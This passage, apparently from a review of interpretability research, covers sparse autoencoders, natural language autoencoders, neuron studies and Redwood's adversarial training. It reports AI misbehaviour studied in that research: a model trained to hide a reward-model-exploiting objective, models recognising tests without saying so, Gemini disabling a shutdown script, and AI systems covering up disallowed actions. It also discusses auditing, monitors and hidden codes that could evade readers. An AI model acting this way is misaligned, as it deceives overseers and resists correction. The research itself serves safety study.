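| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

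Prompting was by far the best method for steering. Subtracting one average from another, the simple technique behind the sleeper-agent detector, beat SAEs at both steering and detection. Even counting words was almost as good at detection as the best SAE feature chosen with labelled examples.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic feature descriptions, which were often about particular words rather than broader ideas. The table supports this explanation for detection, where choosing features with labelled examples raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The descriptions don't explain the poor steering, because choosing features this way slightly lowered the steering score.

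A later explanation was that a feature can recognise a concept well but have little effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, gave each feature two scores. The input score measures whether the feature is active on the words it seems to represent, and the output score measures whether turning it up makes the model write them. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective.

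In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published the most direct reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?*, with a subtitle that reversed the original by claiming that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They replaced the automatic feature descriptions with tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had given their posts, such as "baseball". They matched each feature to the tag that best fit how often the feature was active in each post. They kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters, then steered the model with those features, adjusting the strength for each one. The features steered nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still not as well as prompting.

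The comparison with LoRA is slightly uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from Wu and colleagues, who measured it on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on Jørgensen and Hansen's concepts, perhaps because short tags are easier for a model to understand, so LoRA might have improved too. They also started from features that matched a tag well, whereas a user who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a suitable feature. When they tested random features with the original descriptions, they got results similar to those in AxBench.

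Jørgensen and Hansen's reply therefore refutes the idea that SAE features are generally bad at steering, but not AxBench's practical conclusion. They suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, since developers train models to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who only wants the best tool, and they acknowledge that prompting is hard to match. They call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research, where it can confirm that a feature has the meaning researchers gave it.

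### Interpretable features and useful features

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for practical tasks. They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model scored the interpretability of each SAE's features, and the AxBench procedure measured how well the features steered the model's output.

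To compare the two rankings, the researchers looked at every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's coefficient summarises this as

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The result was 0.298, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. If there were no ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The relationship was stronger among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and indistinguishable from zero among the least sparse.

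Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when turned up, most changed the probabilities of the model's most likely next words. This raised steering scores by 52.5% on average compared with selecting features by output score. Among the selected features, the relationship between interpretability and steering disappeared. An interpretability score is therefore a poor proxy for a feature's usefulness, at least for steering.

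Researchers are still looking for better ways to choose features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. It also found that features pointing in a similar direction to a supervised probe can be about as effective. But someone who already has such a probe may not need the SAE.

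Smith and colleagues found another fault in the usual interpretability score, which averages over all features equally. A dictionary of 10,000 features could have 9,900 that each respond to one rare pair of words, and 100 that are active all the time and do nearly all the reconstruction. If nobody can understand those 100, the dictionary explains very little, but its average score could still be about 99% of the maximum. The team recommended also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often.

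### Known features and random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as known features, and made each artificial activation by adding together about 20 of them in varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and counted how many of the original directions each one recovered.

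When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. It was TopK, the design used by Gao's team at OpenAI, which keeps a fixed number of features active each time. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 despite explaining about two thirds of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features, but TopK's success shows that finding them was possible.

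Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because real concepts are correlated and theirs were independent. But their data was harder than a real model's in one respect, because the artificial features interfered with one another much more. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely they align) of about 1/√d, which is 0.1 in their 100 dimensions but only 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of the real model they tested next. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models.

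For real activations, the researchers used random baselines. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models in the usual way, along with three restricted versions:

- In the first, the dictionary directions stayed at random values, and only the rest of the SAE learned.
- In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.
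- In the third, the encoder weights that determine what each feature responds to stayed random.

If the standard measurements show that an SAE has learned a model's real features, fully trained SAEs should have scored much higher than the restricted versions. Overall, the restricted versions did almost as well, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to recognise a concept. They also matched trained SAEs (0.73 against 0.72) at causal editing, in which researchers alter the features for a word such as "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says that its people speak French.

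The closest matches mostly came from the second version, which is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction at right angles to r that training can choose freely. If a true feature lies along u, the SAE's version of it can reach a similarity of 0.6, about 30 times the typical similarity between random directions. This baseline therefore allows a good deal of learning.

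The versions with fully random parts are a fairer test, and their results were mixed. They explained 58 to 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for a trained SAE, and were clearly worse at causal editing. But at one sparsity level, the version with random directions matched a trained SAE at recognising concepts with a single feature; both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Success on that test is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned anything about the model. They describe their work as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves, and the evidence supports that narrower claim.

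### The four dates

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First hopeful publication | October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues decomposed a one-layer model, shortly after Cunningham's team had published similar results |
| First public objection | July 2024 | An interpretability researcher warned that inserting SAEs made models much worse at predicting text |
| Decisive test | March 2025 | Smith and colleagues reported that SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests |
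| Change in what researchers do | March 2025 | The same team lowered the priority of its basic SAE research |

March 2025 is the best choice for the third date because that is when Smith and colleagues, whose team had invested heavily in SAEs, put the evidence together and acted on it. No single experiment changed their minds. They relied on both AxBench, which appeared in January 2025, and a paper that Kantamneni and colleagues published in February, and the third date could also be either of those months. Few people had looked for such evidence earlier. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, both from 2024.

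## What became of sparse autoencoders, and the dispute over why they were needed

When Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of SAE research in March 2025, they still recommended SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no examples of what researchers are looking for, so they can search its dictionary for anything that stands out. OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to use SAEs in this way.

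### Searching for unexpected causes

The best-known example is the exercise mentioned earlier, in which three of four teams found an objective that colleagues at Anthropic had hidden in a model. The winning teams' methods included SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was made. The model's makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the networks that score answers in RLHF. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, to harmful ones, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. An auditor wins by discovering that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit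 errors in reward models.

In a later version of the game, Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed if the SAE's training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data, which ordinary text search can also do. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search the part of the data that contained the invented documents, the agents often found them almost immediately by typing "reward model".

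In 2025, OpenAI researchers used SAEs to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. They traced it to features for what they called misaligned personas. To find these features, they compared a model before and after the harmful training, selected the features whose activity had changed most, and steered the model with each to see which affected its behaviour. But the features that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour, and the method requires two closely related models.

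Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the selection step with one that needs a single model. For a feature with direction d, they compute

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the model's activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient, which measures how the loss on a particular answer changes as the activation changes. A low loss means the model assigns the answer a high probability. Suppose the activation along d is 3, its average is 1, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.4. Then δ = 0.4 × (3 − 1) = 0.8, so returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.8 and make the answer less likely. δ is zero for a feature at its average, even if increasing it would have a large effect. The researchers calculate δ for a bad answer and a good answer to the same prompt,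 subtract one from the other, and average the difference over many prompts.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared two ways of choosing SAE features, by attribution and by change in activity, on a model trained to give inaccurate health information and on another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both cases, the top 100 features chosen by attribution included more that could steer behaviour than the top 100 chosen by change in activity. The same feature came first both times. It was most active on heated political argument, and turning it up increased misaligned answers by 53% in one experiment and undesirable endorsements by 40% in the other. Few people would have thought to build a probe for provocative language to investigate bad health advice. However, they didn't test SAEs against simpler tools. A steering vector made by subtracting the average activations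 for good answers from those for bad ones might have worked as well.

Anthropic used SAE features in 2026 to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model sometimes ignored the results its software tools returned. In one test, the right answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The researchers drew an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features contribute to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while Claude read the question, and it outweighed the "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. Claude had apparently worked out the answer before seeing the tool's result and relied on its own answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still described SAEs as a valuable tool when it introduced a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE.

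### Two teams change their strategy

In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team extended its doubts about SAEs to the larger programme of reverse-engineering networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from this goal and would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on them.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although researchers had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for this kind of work.

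Google DeepMind gave two main reasons for the change. First, newer models behave in ways more relevant to safety, such as recognising tests or cheating on tasks, but most existing techniques struggle with large models that reason at length and act over many steps. Second, the team was disappointed by what ambitious interpretability had achieved. SAEs still reconstructed activations imperfectly, and the team saw no sign that the error would go away.

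The team was especially critical of how it had measured its own progress. For much of 2024, it had tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. It felt it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, and that it had learned far more from practical tests, including the one on harmful requests. It now recommends choosing a task on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal, and trying the simplest methods first. The team acknowledges that such a task is still a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only detects a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but still miss strategic deception.

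In one investigation, the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, was enough, and the researchers did not need an SAE. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The team remains interested in SAEs for some purposes, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

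One reader objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. The team concedes in the appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this might be right and that some researchers should work that way, but thinks too many already do, because they enjoy it. Another commenter, who had doubted this kind of interpretability for years, thought the outcome was foreseeable but thanked the team for announcing it, because "most people pivot quietly".

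*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey attributes the shift more to the need for such work than to disappointment with the earlier plan. AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" when they acted. The team also expected models' written reasoning to reveal less in future. Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text has been more tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based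 on such tools, although they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Describing activations in words

The most prominent of these tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026. An NLA describes each activation in a few paragraphs of English, rather than in dictionary items that somebody has to interpret. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer writes the description. The activation reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers of its copy, uses the description to predict the activation.

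The verbalizer cannot do this without preparation, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this warm start, they repeated the following steps:

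1. Take an activation h from the original model.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of it.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description z back into an activation, AR(z).
4. Adjust the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − AR(z)‖² as the reward, so that descriptions leading to closer reconstructions become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

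The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start usually reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. For one answer in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user even before the question mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The right probe for this would have been hard to think of in advance.

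Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the auditing game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The auditor could talk to the model but not see its training data, and the researchers trained both the NLA and an SAE only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12 to 15% of the time, while auditors without one found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, which the NLA sometimes identified by naming the Oxford study.

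This is an advantage over SAEs, but auditors with an NLA still failed in at least 85% of their attempts. The NLA also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had already learned from the invented documents. An auditor at an AI company could also start from a copy, so the comparison is fair in practice, but part of the NLA's success may have come from its own knowledge rather than the activations. The result also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never the reward model. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all of the model's training data, but not those who could search only the part containing the Oxford documents, where text search was enough.

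Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Claude recognises a test without saying so. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA descriptions showed signs of this recognition 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations. It generally fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as it should if the measurement is valid. But on a test that tempts Claude to blackmail someone, the NLA detected awareness less often than Claude expressed it in its answers, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer. They recommend using the figures only for comparisons, and note that a linear probe or a follow-up question to Claude might also work.

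### How a readable explanation can be false

The NLA's reward depends only on reconstruction, not on whether the descriptions are true. The two modules could in principle develop a private code, in which odd phrases carry information that a human reader cannot see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it might also infer things that the activation does not contain. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

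The NLA often makes false claims about the text, which are easy to check. On Opus 4.6, about 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were right, but only 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Many of the false claims were close to the truth, such as naming the wrong source in a passage about Korean historical records. Claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more reliable, so the researchers look for repeated themes in the descriptions and check important findings by other means. Nobody can calculate error rates for claims about what a model believes, because there is no ground truth to compare them with.

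One experiment provides some causal evidence that the descriptions capture more than the text. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude nearly always gave an even one. The researchers took the NLA's description, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two to Claude's activations made it give odd numbers much more often than adding a random vector did. But Claude's behaviour in this setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public service.

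*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested what happens when the warm start is wrong. Using Anthropic's code on a small open model, its authors had Claude write false guesses and trained an NLA on them. For comparison they trained another NLA on ordinary guesses:

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
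| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made almost no plausible claims. This resembles a problem with CCS, in which very different sets of answers could have the same loss. A good reconstruction score does not show that a description is true, and in this experiment further training made the ordinary NLA's descriptions less truthful.

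A likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes that word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so much of the score may depend on a small part of the description. Training removed some kinds of nonsense. When every guess ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. The experiment used one small, older model, and its descriptions were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the problem may be milder in larger models.

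In a newer method, Feng (2026, *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*) trained a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction. Researchers can check a text directly by running it through the original model and measuring the activation. The method reconstructed unfamiliar activations better than an NLA and identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well. But the check confirms only that the text activates the direction. A person still has to decide what the examples have in common, as with SAE features.

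### The case for reading neurons directly

This work began from the belief that single neurons are too confusing to study. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence for that belief. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2019 he and a colleague found the circuit (a group of connected neurons) that became the standard illustration of superposition. It was in an image network called InceptionV1, where a feature for cars seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of the right kind.

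He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Hardly any neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he found 99 to 100% of those in the retrained version easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were the explanation, each neuron in the smaller networks should have represented more unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons represented broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had neurons for particular kinds of car.

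For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity separately. He explains many of the apparently confused neurons as ones whose jobs grew by association. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

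Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and on what counts as one job. The definition of a job matters a great deal, because a generous observer can find a connection between almost any two things. Bricken and colleagues showed that training can favour neurons with unrelated jobs even without superposition, so researchers have to measure how often this happens.

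In November, Goodfire published more measurements, on a newer Qwen model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations on each input raised the loss by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that the strong activations, which are easier to interpret, account for most of the model's performance. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, a language model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, and could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

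The objections to SAEs also apply here. A small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing much of the compute used to train a model. Distinguishing activating passages from random text is an easy test that even a much too broad description can pass. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows programme, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The study also addressed two other old objections to interpreting individual neurons. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Although a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, those neurons mostly represent concepts related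 to the fact.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than the original objection covered. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its output is clear, but someone monitoring it for signs of hacking would get false alarms from discussions of the Bible. The study also interprets each neuron's output using the Jacobian lens, a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise can corrupt this lens, and offer an improved version.

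If these findings hold up, they would give researchers reason to return to studying networks neuron by neuron, an approach they largely gave up because so many neurons seemed to make no sense. The older measurements could still be correct, since Bricken's team studied a one-layer model, and both models and tools have changed since then. But the usual reason for training an SAE on a layer of neurons would be much weaker, because researchers could study the neurons directly, without losing information in reconstruction. The case for SAEs elsewhere in a model would be less affected. Many SAEs, like NLAs, work on the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from one layer to the next, and the new studies do not show that its individual entries are interpretable.

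The new evidence is mostly about whether people can understand neurons, and the most encouraging evidence for SAEs in 2023 was also about whether people could understand what they found. A practical test would be more informative, such as comparing a detector built from a few neurons with a linear probe on unfamiliar harmful requests. The Fellows have begun to apply neurons to practical problems, including unlearning. All three publications were at most about two months old at the beginning of December 2026, while DeepMind's report on its harmful-request test came 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*.

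## Adversarial training against rare failures: a correction by the authors

Unlike probes and sparse autoencoders, which only examine a model, adversarial training changes it. Researchers search for inputs on which the model fails, train it on them, and search again. In 2022 Redwood Research, a small nonprofit alignment lab, tried to use this method to make a story-writing system almost never describe someone being injured. It announced encouraging results in May and said four months later that the announcement had been too positive.

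### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Most safety training improves a model's average behaviour. That may be enough when one bad answer does little harm, but not when a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe in a few actions. In Redwood's paper *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) defined the goal for such systems as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use.

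Let P(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, and fail(x) the chance that the model fails on it. Then

average failure rate = Σ P(x) · fail(x)

worst-case failure rate = the largest fail(x) for any x

Suppose a model always fails on one input, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing. This adds only a billionth to the average failure rate, and a test on 100,000 random inputs would almost certainly miss it. But the worst-case failure rate is 100%, and anyone who knows the input can make the model fail whenever they like.

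Ziegler related both rates to deceptive AI in an interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). A model that only pretends to share its developers' goals could wait for a clear sign that training is over and then misbehave. Searching for adversarial inputs is meant to expose this. The model could also misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably never do so in training but eventually would in long use. In that case the failure rate on ordinary inputs matters.

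*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training as two nested problems. The inner one finds the inputs with the highest loss L, and the outer one adjusts the model's weights θ to lower it:

minimise over θ: [maximum over x of L(θ, x)]

In work on image classifiers, x is usually a picture with changes too small to alter the right answer, so a computer can search without human help. Redwood allowed any text, and rewording a sentence can remove the injury it describes, so people had to check every example.

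### A filter for fan fiction

Christiano, who co-wrote ARC's report on latent knowledge, proposed the project. The system received three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth that did not introduce or worsen an injury to a person or animal. Anything at least as bad as a bruise counted as an injury, including illness and death. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but ordinary people could recognise them and no simple program could. The team expected the same to be true of real catastrophes.

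The researchers left the story generator unchanged and trained a smaller network, the classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence contained an injury. The system drew sentences from the generator until the classifier accepted one. A filter that rejected everything would be perfectly safe, so the team also measured quality by having people compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. If filtering did not affect quality, people would prefer the filtered sentence 50% of the time. The team chose the strictest threshold at which it could be confident that this rate was above 48%.

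The classifier rejected any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% probability of injury, including about a quarter of harmless sentences. The sentences that passed still won about 49% of comparisons with unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Filan suggested that filtering would hurt performance more on a task like winning at Go, where few moves are good, and Ziegler agreed.

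The team attacked the classifier in three rounds. Contractors first wrote passages that described an injury but got a low score. A language model then paraphrased those passages to produce more. In the last round, contractors revised existing passages with software that sped up the search. Other people checked the passages, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. The 18,910 training examples from the three rounds replaced the same number of ordinary ones, so any improvement had to come from the kind of example, not the number.

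### The results of May 2022

The unfiltered generator described a new injury in 2.4% of ordinary cases, and the filter reduced this to about 0.003%. That 800-fold improvement was prominent in the paper's abstract, but it came from the original classifier and the strict threshold, not from adversarial training.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
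| Estimated failure rate of the whole system | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Time to find a failure, with software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find a failure, without software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The two failure rates differ, although the number of misses is the same, because the researchers weighted each accepted sentence:

failure rate = Σ w · c / Σ w, where w = 1/a

Here c is 1 if the sentence contains an injury and 0 otherwise, and a is the share of possible continuations of that story that the classifier accepts. In a battle scene, the classifier might accept only 5% of continuations, or one in 20. The real system generates continuations until one is accepted, so an accepted sentence from that scene counts 20 times. With only two misses, these weights make the estimate very uncertain. The 95% interval was 0 to 0.0070% before adversarial training and 0 to 0.0056% after it.

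Even zero failures in 100,000 tests would have ruled out only failure rates above roughly 0.003%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. At a rate of 0.003%, a system that wrote 100 million sentences would fail about 3,000 times.

Redwood's costs also showed the gap between average and worst case. The team estimated that finding one failure of the original classifier at random would take about 30,000 passages and $10,000. A contractor with the software could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. Adversarial training doubled the time, which would raise the cost to about $16 at the same wage.

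The final classifier did catch most of the passages that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. Passages that fooled it usually fooled the earlier versions too, so the training seemed to remove weaknesses without creating many new ones.

A commenter on Redwood's announcement asked whether the project had worked. The commenter had hoped that failures would become many orders of magnitude harder to find, and saw a doubling as almost no change. A member of the team replied that the classifier was still robust by normal standards, but that he too had hoped for more. He thought the team had made more progress on attack than on defence, and estimated that the software made attacks about ten times faster.

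That estimate was also wrong. It came from an informal test in which one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the software and every three and a half hours without it. Ziegler and colleagues measured the effect properly for the final version of the paper and found that the software made contractors only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. In the new abstract, they reported the attack times and no longer mentioned the 0.003% failure rate.

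### The follow-up of September 2022

Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the August interview. On 17 September, he wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the tone of the announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". Redwood added a note to the original post. The researchers who made early claims for SAE probes also withdrew them.

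The team had originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never described an injury. They now said they had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, adversarial training had not made them rarer, and some of the remaining ones were blatant. After the paper came out, one researcher used the software for about 40 minutes and produced a passage that plainly stated a character had died. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

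A second check showed that the classifier had learned little. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the strict threshold, it labelled more than 99% of held-out software-assisted attacks as harmless, although people had judged most of them injurious. The improvement in May therefore seems to have come mainly from scores rising slightly above a very low threshold. The researchers thought their 304-million-parameter network was too small to learn much from so few examples.

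They also blamed several of their own choices. They had told contractors to get the lowest possible score while keeping the injury, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had died earlier. The training data contained few blatant failures, so it is unsurprising that blatant failures remained.

The team had also updated the classifier only once during the software-assisted round, so contractors could keep repeating tactics that worked. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of those attacks without getting better at recognising injuries. Frequent retraining would have forced contractors to find new tactics.

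The most basic complaint was that a classifier could fail at the task simply because it did not understand a sentence. Four passages in the ordinary test data were missed by at least one version of the classifier, and the researchers thought only one of them clearly involved an injury. In another, a character remarks that Logan "didn't look so good" last time, which could mean that he had been hurt or that he had been drunk. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little about alignment from that. The catastrophes that worry the team most, such as a model hacking a data centre and feeding its operators false readings, require skill. A model capable of that should also be able to recognise and avoid it, if training gives it the right incentives. The researchers wished they had counted only vividly described injuries as failures, trained the classifier on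 a broader definition to leave a safety margin, and then trained the generator itself.

### The failed attempt and the approach

The team did not take the result as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because its own mistakes might explain the failure. It concluded only that robustness on a hard task would be difficult to achieve, and still considered the approach one of the most promising for preventing rare catastrophes. One critic found the failure "wholly unsurprising" after almost a decade of similar attempts. On a standard image benchmark, even the best defences classified fewer than half of the pictures correctly when attackers could make barely visible changes to them.

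That record is a good reason to doubt that anyone will eliminate every failure, but image classifiers are an imperfect comparison. They have to give the right answer every time, whereas a safety filter can reject anything doubtful, as Redwood's did. The team never tested its own diagnosis, so it is still unknown whether a larger model, more blatant examples and frequent updates would have produced a robust injury filter. The team moved to simpler tasks that a program could check because making all those changes would have meant almost starting again.

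The four dates are unusually close together:

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First hopeful publication | May 2022 | Ziegler and colleagues published the paper, having described the project while it was under way |
| First public objection | May 2022 or soon after | A commenter pointed out that finding failures had become only twice as hard |
| Decisive test | September 2022 | The team reported a blatant failure and found that the classifier had barely learned from the attacks |
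| Change in what researchers do | August 2022 | Ziegler said the team was now working on simpler tasks |

The same team was responsible for the correction and the decisive test, so the correction came before the test was published. The main numbers had been public since May, and the follow-up mostly changed the team's stated interpretation of them.

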